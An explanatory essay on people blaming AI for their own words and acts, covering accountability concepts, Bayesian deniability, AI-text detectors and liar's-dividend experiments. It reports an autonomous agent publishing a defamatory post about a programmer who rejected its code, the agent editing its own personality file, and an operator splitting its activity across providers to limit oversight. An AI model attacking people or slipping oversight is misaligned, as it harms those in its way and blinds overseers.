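# Blaming the AI: how attributing one's own words and acts to AI systems affects accountability

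## What does it mean to disown one's conduct by pointing to an AI?

To disown one's conduct is to deny that one's words or acts are one's own. People have long done this by blaming a forger, a subordinate or a machine. They can now also blame an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because such systems write letters, imitate voices, make videos and carry out tasks on a computer. Sometimes the AI system did do what it is blamed for. Donald Trump described the temptation to blame AI when he spoke to reporters in the Oval Office on 2 September 2025. "If something happens really bad, just blame AI," he said, according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2025), and a moment later he added that he might have to do so himself.

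*Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025) describes Trump's response when a reporter asked him about a video that an Instagram account had posted the day before. In the video, a person puts one foot out onto a second-floor windowsill of the White House and drops what looks like a black plastic bag, and later something long and white follows it. Trump called the video "probably AI-generated". He said the windows were sealed and bulletproof and weighed about 600 pounds each, and he held to this after a Fox News reporter showed him the pictures on a phone. Hours earlier, a White House official had told TIME, Bennett's magazine, that this was a contractor doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away, which implied that the footage was real. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found none of the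 usual signs of AI generation in the video. The shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent, and the flags moved as real flags do. Newsday (2025) reported that the White House did not answer a message about the discrepancy.

This is a slightly odd example of disowning, because Trump was not in the video, nobody had accused him of anything, and a bag going out of a window is a minor matter. He may also have been sincere, since Michelle Obama had complained on television in 2015 that the windows of the residence did not open. But he said that he saw "so many phony things", and the abundance of fakes is why people often believe a denial of this kind. He also recognized that the same denial would help someone whose recording was genuine. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of falsely dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

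### Three different claims

People who point to an AI do not all claim the same thing, and the differences decide what a listener would have to check.

Someone who says "An AI made that, not me" is claiming false authorship, meaning that an AI system produced words or a recording that pass as their own. A tenant who has left a landlord an abusive voicemail can falsely say that somebody cloned the tenant's voice. *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (Lead Stories, 2026) covers a case in which the denial was true. A fake video showed a man presenting himself as a former student of the Texas politician James Talarico, and the real man said that it was not him. *AICID* (2026), which proposes giving AI authors their own identifiers, cites a documented case of a researcher who did not know that somebody had published an AI-written article in that researcher's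 name.

People also mistake real recordings for fakes. In *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026), Lead Stories checked a recording of the actor criticizing two California politicians after users had called it fake in a community note, a correction that users attach to a social media post. Six detection tools rated the original recording as real, and the press had covered Gibson's statements.

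"The agent did it by itself" is a claim of delegation, in which the person admits setting an AI system to work but denies choosing the particular action it took. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to cut the household bills, and it cancels her father's phone contract. She may well be right when she tells him that the agent did it.

Someone who says "The AI drafted it, I only approved it" is claiming that the work was shared. A news story about the White House video, *Trump says the video of garbage bags* (Smith, 2025), shows where such a claim could arise. In a closing note, the publisher, Fortune, discloses that it used generative AI to help with an initial draft and that an editor verified the accuracy of the information. The story describes "multiple dark objects" coming out of the window, while Bennett describes one black bag and something long and white. The difference is trivial, and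 a reader cannot tell whether the model or a person chose the phrase. If a reader complained, though, somebody at Fortune could disown the phrase by replying that the AI had written it. Fortune does not do this in the published note, since it says an editor checked the facts.

A person who claims false authorship denies any part in the matter, so a listener testing the claim would want to know where the file came from. A person who claims delegation admits to starting it, so the listener would want to know what they told the agent to do. A person who points to shared work admits to having had the final say, so the listener would want to know how carefully they read the draft.

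### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

In everyday speech these four words run together, and much of the confusion over AI comes from sliding between them.

*Responsibility* means being a fitting target of moral praise or blame for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most philosophical accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; must be able to know and consider the possible consequences; and must be able to act free from compulsion. A claim of false authorship, if true, removes the causal connection. Someone who claims delegation usually concedes the connection but disputes control or foresight. In shared work all three conditions normally hold, because the person could have read the draft and refused it, so they can ask only for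 a smaller share of the blame.

Much of the AI literature borrows its definition of *accountability* from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a superior, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He also counts press conferences as an informal version of this relationship. By that standard the reporters in the Oval Office were a forum, though a weak one, and the White House's silence about the discrepancy meant they could do little except publish it.

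*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Responsibility covers much more than liability, including who ought to explain, though an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing observes that people often equate the two.

*Blame* has two senses. In the causal sense, one can blame a hurricane for wrecking a harbour or a cat for breaking a vase. Moral philosophers are concerned with the other sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes as a response to a moral agent for wrong or otherwise objectionable conduct. They disagree about whether the core of this response is a judgement, an emotion such as resentment, a change in the relationship or a form of protest. Most would agree that one can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. For example, a criminal's partner may recognise that a robbery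 was wrong but feel only admiration for how well it was carried out.

It makes sense to blame an AI as a cause, but problems arise when causal blame replaces moral blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of this in a 1996 essay on computers as scapegoats, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, updates the warning. Her comparison is with a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting although nobody thinks it intended anything.

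An invented case shows how responsibility, accountability, liability and blame can fall on different parties. The office manager of a small clinic sets up an AI agent to send patients their test results. The supplier has warned her that it sometimes confuses patients with the same surname, but she is behind with her work and switches it on anyway. It sends one man's results to another patient. The manager is responsible because she knew the danger, had control and chose freely. The clinic's director had never heard of the warning but is accountable, because the health regulator will call the director in to explain. If the law awards the man compensation, the clinic as a company is liable. The man knows none of this, so he telephones and blames the receptionist, who had no part in the error. In AI governance, the manager is the agent's *operator*, the person who sets up, instructs or runs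 it, and the clinic is its *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use.

Not every philosopher would describe the director that way. Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) reports a prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without also being responsible for it. Nissenbaum holds that people can be, for example when the cause was their subordinate, pet or machine. Her usage fits institutional practice better. Cooper and colleagues point out that an organisation or a law may designate someone as accountable because they are wealthy, hold a senior position or can give an explanation. The usage also matters a great deal for disowning conduct, because under her usage a person who shows that the AI was the cause may escape responsibility and still owe an account.

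### Why "the AI did it" is easier to believe than "the computer made a mistake"

People made a similar excuse about computers decades ago. In 1975 a gas customer in Shreveport, Louisiana, received a bill for $42,474.58, up from around $14 the month before. A company representative explained, "The computer went haywire." *Still a Few Bugs in the System* (1976), a column that Creative Computing's editors devoted to such explanations, retells the story and calls the computer a "convenient scapegoat" for errors that came from programmers, keypunch operators and careless data collection.

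Much of the public seems to have agreed with them. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 67% of 300 adults agreed that programmers and operators make mistakes but computers are for the most part free of error, and 19% disagreed. In a later telephone survey of 600 Florida residents, *Equipment malfunctions and attribution of causality* (2000), 71% attributed the malfunction of a new piece of equipment to themselves and 24% to the machine. This is thin evidence about excuses, because respondents in these surveys weren't judging another person's story. Still, it suggests that a speaker who blamed the machine was contradicting what many listeners already thought.

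Two kinds of technology have changed the speaker's position. A *language model* is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well. It then writes an answer by adding one likely fragment after another. Related systems produce images, voices and video. An *AI agent* is typically a language model that other software connects to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The operator gives it a goal. The model writes out a next step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats, without anyone having to approve each step, until the task is finished or something stops it.

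Fluent output makes false authorship and shared work believable. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls text that someone writes with generative AI "practically indistinguishable" from text that a person writes without it. Similarly, *AICID* says that a journal submission from an AI author looks identical to one from a human, and that only a manual investigation can reveal the difference. The gas company's story required a breakdown, which an outsider can ask about, but a model can produce a cruel, well-turned email in somebody's name while working normally.

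An AI's ability to act independently also makes it easier to disown tasks delegated to it. Lechterman notes that much of AI's value comes from reaching results in ways that people did not foresee, as when a self-driving car takes an unexpected route to the right address. An operator who says "I never told it to do that" may therefore be describing ordinary use. The word "autonomous" also makes the claim more persuasive. Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it can perform complex tasks for long periods without a person in the loop, while moral philosophers call someone autonomous if they act on their own authentic thoughts and motives. A listener who takes the word in the philosophers' sense has already partly accepted that the AI agent is to blame.

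Errors have also become harder to blame on anyone. Cooper and colleagues write that in 1996 it may have been evident that calling an error a "bug" was a ploy to dodge blame, whereas some errors of machine-learning systems do come from the systems' statistical nature. They imagine a skin cancer detection system with an expected accuracy of 94%. When it misclassifies a patient, the developers can truthfully say that they expected some errors, but that doesn't tell the patient whether someone was careless.

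### When the claim is true

Each of the three claims can be true, but a true claim is not always an excuse. Philosophers distinguish justifying an act, which means arguing that it was not wrong, from excusing it, which means granting that it was wrong but arguing that blame would be unfair. *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) treats excusing conditions as considerations of fairness that limit blame as a response to wrongdoing. A true claim of false authorship is strictly neither a justification nor an excuse, because the person accused, like the man in the fake video, did not do the act.

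When a person delegates a task to an AI, their blame for what it does depends on what they could have expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing recounts the case of a programmer who released a self-copying program, a "worm", onto the early internet as an experiment and lost control of it when it multiplied much faster than he had expected. The worm did spread by itself, and at the time it was debatable whether he had been negligent, because people had so little experience with such programs. Today nobody would accept that excuse, because everyone in the field knows what worms do. Operators of AI agents are probably losing the excuse in the same way, as each widely reported surprise makes the next one easier to foresee. Some philosophers argue that there will still be harms for which no human meets the conditions for blame, a problem known as a *responsibility gap*.

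Scholarly publishing already holds people responsible for work they produce with AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Publishers such as Elsevier let authors use the tools on condition that people check the output and remain responsible for the final content. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) collects these policies. Under them, authors who say "the AI drafted it" are making a disclosure they already owe, and they remain responsible for the text. Saying it may even work against them. *The Ethics of Generative AI* relays an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that someone who writes with an AI's help can still be blamed if things go wrong but does not earn corresponding praise if they go well.

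People who work with AI tools seem to distinguish between feeling that work is theirs and being accountable for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) describes a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt that code was less their own, and gave the AI more of the credit for it, as the AI's contribution grew. Their willingness to accept accountability for systems in real use stayed comparatively stable. The participants only said what they would accept, and they might act differently after a serious failure. But the finding shows that a person can sincerely think "this isn't really mine" without also thinking "I won't answer for it."

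*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that disclosure can reveal that an AI took part, but cannot determine who understands the resulting judgement, endorses it and will answer for it. In Fortune's note, readers can learn how the draft began from the mention of generative AI, but they need the sentence about the editor to know whom to ask.

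## When can outsiders not tell whether a person or an AI acted?

Someone who hears "the AI did it" can rarely inspect the speaker's computer, so they must infer from an email, a recording or a blog post who or what was behind it. A person has *plausible deniability* when others lack the evidence to disprove the person's denial. AI gives people more plausible deniability, and basic probability theory shows how much more and under what conditions.

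### When a denial works

Suppose that two business partners have fallen out and one of them receives a threatening email from the other's account. The accused partner says that an AI system produced it. Let p be the probability, before anyone takes the email into account, that he would do such a thing. Let q be the chance that an email like this would exist even if he had not done it. To keep the sum simple, assume that if he did it, the email was certain to exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that he did it:

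p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The top of the fraction covers the cases in which he did it. The bottom adds the cases in which he didn't and the email turned up anyway. With p at 0.5, the result is 0.99 when q is 0.01 and 0.83 when q is 0.2. Among 1,000 accused people, half of them guilty, all 500 guilty people have such an email against them. The same is true of 5 innocent people when q is 0.01, and 100 when q is 0.2.

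The quantity q is the chance that somebody used AI software to produce this email from this account, or that an AI agent sent it unasked. People can easily overestimate q because AI software can imitate almost anyone's prose, but an impostor would also have needed a motive and a way into the account.

The denial itself contributes very little, because a guilty partner would blame the AI just as an innocent one would. If both are certain to do so, the probability of guilt stays at 0.83. If an innocent partner would always blame the AI and a guilty one would do so nine times in ten, the probability falls only to 0.82. The accused could have benefited almost as much by keeping quiet, provided the listener already knew what AI systems can do. A denial becomes stronger evidence when it comes with something an innocent person could produce more easily than a guilty one, such as an agent's complete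 message history.

A fall in the probability of guilt from 0.99 to 0.83 can decide whether someone is punished, because institutions seldom punish in proportion to probability. They usually punish above some level of confidence and otherwise do nothing. If the partners' professional body requires 90% confidence, the accused loses his licence at 0.99 and keeps it at 0.83. In the crowd of 1,000, all 500 guilty people go free, because the body cannot tell them apart from the 100 innocent people with the same evidence against them. For a threshold t, this happens once q exceeds p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t), which is about 0.11 when p is 0.5 and t is 0.9. A body that requires only that guilt be more likely than not would still punish the accused at 0.83.

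The starting probability, p, also matters. With q at 0.2, a person with no known grudge and a p of 0.1 comes out at 0.36, while someone with a p of 0.9, perhaps because they have sent such emails before, comes out at 0.98. The excuse therefore helps people most when others had little reason to suspect them.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Nobody knows the exact values of p and q in a real dispute. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, had to estimate similar quantities in February 2026 after an attack on him. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month.

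An account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a change that might make matplotlib slightly faster. The proposal responded to a task labeled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The website of the account's persona, "MJ Rathbun", described it as an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh closed the proposal, explaining that the task was "intended for human contributors", as Mossdorf reported in *WTF*, a news story for the German site heise. The maintainers had set such tasks aside to help newcomers learn. They also required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood it.

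The account answered with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the post used his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, attributed the rejection to insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as facts. The account later posted an apology and kept proposing code to other projects. Shambaugh couldn't find out who had deployed it, because people can set up an OpenClaw agent without registering anywhere.

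Shambaugh used the account's activity to judge whether a person had written the attack and signed it as an AI. Robert Lehmann, who had read his appeal for forensic help, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to chart the activity. Shambaugh collected fuller data and found that the account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. He also checked which hours of the day the account was active, but much of its activity was replies to other people, so he thought the result mainly reflected when users in the United States were online.

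The 59-hour pattern is strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand. It is much weaker evidence about whether a person ordered the attack, because an operator could have typed one sentence of instruction and left the same trail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with three equally likely explanations: the agent acted unprompted, the operator told it to attack, or a human posed as an agent. Suppose also that the pattern is certain under either of the first two explanations and has a 2% chance under the third. After seeing the data, the observer should give the human impostor a probability of about 1% and the other two explanations 49.5% each.

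The operator then came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work. When it reported someone's comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. The statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

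They also published the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when right. The file contained no request for cruelty and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

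Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for the first explanation included the speed of the research, the lack of further attacks, and the contrast between the agent's polished prose and the operator's misspellings. But the operator was anonymous, had waited six days to come forward, and could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. Outsiders had no logs beyond the public GitHub activity.

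Some of the items on his first list are weaker evidence than they seem. The difference in prose style suggests that a model chose the words, but that would also be true if the operator had ordered the attack. The SOUL.md in the operator's statement largely matched one that the agent's account had posted, but the operator could upload to the same blog, so the two copies are not independent. A guilty operator would have made the same denial. The agent commented that guidance to stop arguing came only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gave the comment little weight. His 75% estimate is a reasonable personal judgement, though someone who discounted these items might consider the first two explanations closer in probability.

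Whether the denial succeeds depends on the charge. By Shambaugh's odds, there is a 25% chance that a human chose the attack, so the accusation that the operator ordered it fails even a "more likely than not" standard. But there is a 95% chance that the operator ran an agent that published it, and the operator admits this. The operator also left the agent running for six days afterwards and has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

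Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters less than people suppose. Either somebody ordered the attack, which means harassment has become easy and hard to trace, or software attacked a person who stood in the way of its task without being told to. He is right about the danger to future targets, but the difference between ordering an attack and failing to prevent one still matters for judging the operator. The operator is the only known person who might have the messages that would settle which happened. They had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

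### People posing as AI agents on Moltbook

People can also disown their words in advance by publishing them under an AI's name. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, made this very easy. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while humans watched. Within days, its posts about overthrowing humanity and a new religion called Crustafarianism had alarmed people well outside the technology world.

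*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a database that anyone could read and alter, with 1.5 million registered agents belonging to about 17,000 human owners. A person could post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request, and Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million users, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Meta still announced in March that it was buying the site, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

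In *Humans on Moltbook*, Propensity Labs examined the 1,000 most popular posts and concluded that humans had probably written two-thirds of them. They also attributed to humans 54 of the 93 posts they had flagged as power-seeking. Each post's score was based 70% on a language model's judgement of the writing and 30% on statistics such as variety of vocabulary and sentence length. Propensity Labs give no error rate for this method, and errors could change the result substantially. If the method recognised every human post but mistook half of the AI posts for human ones, the true human share would be one-third. They also acknowledge that people could have posted text that an AI wrote for them, which an analysis of style would miss.

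In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to judge whether a person had influenced an account. OpenClaw agents wake on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length to get the coefficient of variation. An account that posts every four hours scores close to 0, while one that posts three times in ten minutes and then not again for two days scores well above 1. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1). The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

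Li also traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about AI consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle band. Li still attributed the manifestos to people, because they fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of posts after an outage that forced owners to log their agents in again.

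These figures are uncertain. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on and had to leave out 82% of accounts because they had posted too little. Signs of human involvement in the content of posts, such as promotional language, showed no significant association with the timing classes. The main remaining check is the outage, but Li gives conflicting explanations of what happened after it. In one, irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, because regular agents had to wait until their owners noticed the outage. In the other, the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart because those agents needed no one to reconnect them. The two counts could both be correct, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. The length of the outage is also uncertain, since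 Li calls it 44 hours but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart.

Irregular timing doesn't show that a human wrote a post. An owner who tells an agent to "post something about consciousness now" disrupts its posting rhythm, but the model still writes every sentence. When Shambaugh considered whether a human had posed as MJ Rathbun, he cited Li's figure as the share of Moltbook activity that came from "humans masquerading as bots", though he added that it might reflect prompting. The figure is actually a share of the accounts Li could classify, and it measures human influence rather than authorship.

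Other researchers made no estimate. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) could not verify that the content came from autonomous agents, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not validate that all the accounts were non-human. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count as human. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Huamani that the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that a human had chosen. Cobus Greyling of the agent developer Kore.ai went further, saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook*, 2026). By that standard the human share is 100%, since a person set up every agent.

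People could pose as agents on Moltbook, and they probably had considerable influence on the famous posts. Nobody has established what share of the posts people wrote themselves. Someone could have typed a threat, posted it under an agent's name and later blamed the agent, and a reader could not have proved otherwise.

### What AI-text detectors can settle

People can run a disputed text through a detector, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote it. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares detectors by their *false positive rate*, the share of human texts they label as AI, and their *false negative rate*, the share of AI texts they label as human. Commercial detectors did much better than free, open-source ones, which mislabelled up to 78% of human text, according to a University of Chicago research brief on the study, BFI's *Artificial Writing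 and Automated Detection* (2025). Jabarian and Imas found that only one tool, Pangram, could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

Tests in 2026 confirm that the best detectors rarely mistake purely human prose for AI. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. Epoch AI, a research group, set a harder test with the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 authors had published before 2022, and had three leading models write new passages of similar length. The models wrote some from a prompt of a few words and others to imitate an author's style after reading five of that author's passages.

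| Detector | Human text labelled AI | AI text from a basic prompt missed | AI text imitating an author missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat more because several passages came from each author. Error rates also rise outside these clean conditions. All three commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's report on Jabarian and Imas's study, and many disputed messages are that short. Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles and found that they gave different verdicts on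 118.

It is harder to tell who wrote a text when a person and a model produced it together. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. When the model only polished an existing abstract, but was free to rephrase as well as correct grammar, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for the older papers and 80% for those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers then put the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and each detector missed at least 96% of them. An author who openly used AI to polish an abstract would have been far more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write the whole abstract and then disguised it.

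Even a detector with a low error rate can mislead an institution that checks many people. Suppose 2% of a company's staff have AI write their reports, and a detector catches 90% of those reports and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About a third of the people it flags will be innocent. Repeated checks add to the risk. At a 1% error rate per text, an honest person has about an 8% chance of at least one false flag over eight texts, if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a similar increase for applicants who submitted several essays. The error rate per essay also rose about tenfold when GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts were counted as AI use.

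Most of these tests address the worry that a person has passed off AI text as their own. Someone who disowns a message makes the opposite claim, which detectors are less useful for checking. Suppose the accused business partner says somebody used AI to imitate him, and Pangram labels the email "human". If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and the detector always recognises human writing, Epoch AI's overall miss rate for imitations raises the probability that he wrote it to 0.91. With the miss rate for scientific writing, the probability is 0.80. If the impostor used a humanizer as effective as the one Karr and colleagues tested, it is 0.51, so the label is almost no evidence that he wrote the email. The listener doesn't know which of these miss rates applies.

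An "AI" verdict doesn't clear him either, because he may have asked a model to write the threat. He may also have written it himself and had a model polish it, which would give him a fair chance of getting an "AI" verdict to show his accusers. Even a perfect detector could establish only that a model had worded MJ Rathbun's post, not whether the operator had asked for it.

Karr and colleagues recommend treating a score as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. When someone disowns a message, the comparable evidence is the instructions they gave the AI system and the record of who had access to the account. Signed logs and watermarks can make such evidence harder to forge, but only if somebody set them up before the dispute began.

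## Does calling a real recording AI-generated protect the speaker?

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argue that warning the public about deepfakes (recordings in which AI has fabricated or altered someone's face or voice) also helps people who deny real recordings. They coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit and expect it to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. They also mention a riskier tactic, in which the accused person produces a doctored recording that seems to contradict the accusation.

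A false denial could help the speaker in two ways. It may make listeners unsure whether the event happened, so that they hold it against the speaker less, as the probability model in the previous section describes. It may also give supporters a reason to stay loyal when they already want one. Chesney and Citron call awareness of deepfakes a "convenient excuse for motivated reasoners", meaning people who reason towards the conclusion they want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that the harm is less that voters believe fakes than that they have a licence to disbelieve genuine material. Better forensic tools would reduce honest uncertainty, but they may do little about people who only wanted an excuse.

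### The American experiments

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested both effects through five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript.

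The researchers then showed most participants a response from the politician, which the researchers had written. In one version, quoted in Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, the politician pointed to the amount of misinformation in circulation and said that "you can't know what's true these days". In another, meant to rally supporters, the politician blamed opponents who would say anything to cause harm. A comparison group saw no response, as if the politician had kept quiet. Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four ratings.

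Two of the studies used both transcripts and videos. The table gives the gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues cite a convention that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Fieldwork | The politician's claim | After a transcript | After a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | No significant gain |
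| February 2021 | Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Nobody can know what is true | 0.24 | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the February 2021 study, 44% of participants who read a transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial.

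The claim about uncertainty and the claim about opponents both raised support across party lines. Schiff and colleagues had expected the first to work best on independents and the second to work best on the politician's own party. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. On average, members of the other party moved from strongly refusing support to merely refusing it, so the politician would have faced less hostility but probably won few of their votes.

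The denials' effect on belief is less clear. In three studies they had no significant effect on whether people believed the story. The last study asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed he or she had, compared with 36% after the claim about uncertainty and 35% after the claim about opponents. The wording of the question may explain the difference between the studies, but some participants may also have come to like the politician more for fighting back, whatever they thought had happened.

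One study, in October 2021, used only transcripts and compared the claim about uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did and by 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore don't establish that talk of misinformation works better than a plain denial. Politicians were already dismissing real recordings as fake before deepfakes. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

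### Why denials worked against text but not video

People tend to trust video because it resembles seeing something for themselves. With a transcript, they have to choose between the politician's word and a report, and in these experiments the researchers had removed most signs of which news organisation was reporting. The politician also responded differently, calling the story false and misleading after a transcript but alleging a deepfake after a video. Alleging a deepfake is bolder and, as Schiff and colleagues acknowledge, perhaps less plausible. The consistent benefit in these studies therefore comes from denying a written report and has very little to do with AI.

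The video results are also old, as the fieldwork ended in November 2022 and synthetic video has improved greatly since. Between the two video studies, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and only the later study found that calling a real video fake helped the speaker at all. Growing awareness might explain that, but the later study also ran just after an election, when party feeling was high, and recruited people through a different survey company. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the researchers raise the possibility that false claims about video will work better as awareness increases.

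### A German experiment with the opposite result

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a large benefit to speakers from calling a video AI-generated. They ran their experiment in early 2024 with German-speaking volunteers recruited online. After excluding careless responses, they had 182 participants, mostly students, with an average age of about 30.

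Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American state politician, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, slurring words and pausing. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media alongside a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read an invented statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an invented apology.

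On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who read the deepfake claim rated the Texan's leadership ability at 4.39 on average, compared with 2.97 among those who read the apology. For the Connecticut politician, the averages were 4.07 and 3.01. The overall difference is about one standard deviation, roughly five times the typical gain in the American transcript studies. The deepfake claim also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

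The apology probably explains much of the difference from the American video results. Schiff and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which participants could easily take as a confession to being drunk at work. Without a group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much the denial raised the ratings and how much the apology lowered them. Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis supports this explanation, since the belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings. Even that share is uncertain, because people who thought well of the politician may have been readier to doubt the video.

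Another explanation, from Grohmann and colleagues, is that participants in the American studies found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and familiar information tends to seem truer. The German participants had mostly never heard of the politicians and had no party loyalty at stake. The evidence also differed, and it is easier to believe that someone altered a recording to make a person sound drunk than that someone fabricated a whole offensive remark.

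Doubts about video in general may also have grown by 2024. Participants who had just read the Texan's apology, in which he accepted that the footage was real, still rated his video 4.09 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), where 4 meant undecided. The researchers defined deepfakes before asking the question, which may have raised some suspicion, but a denial should be more likely to succeed with an audience this unsure.

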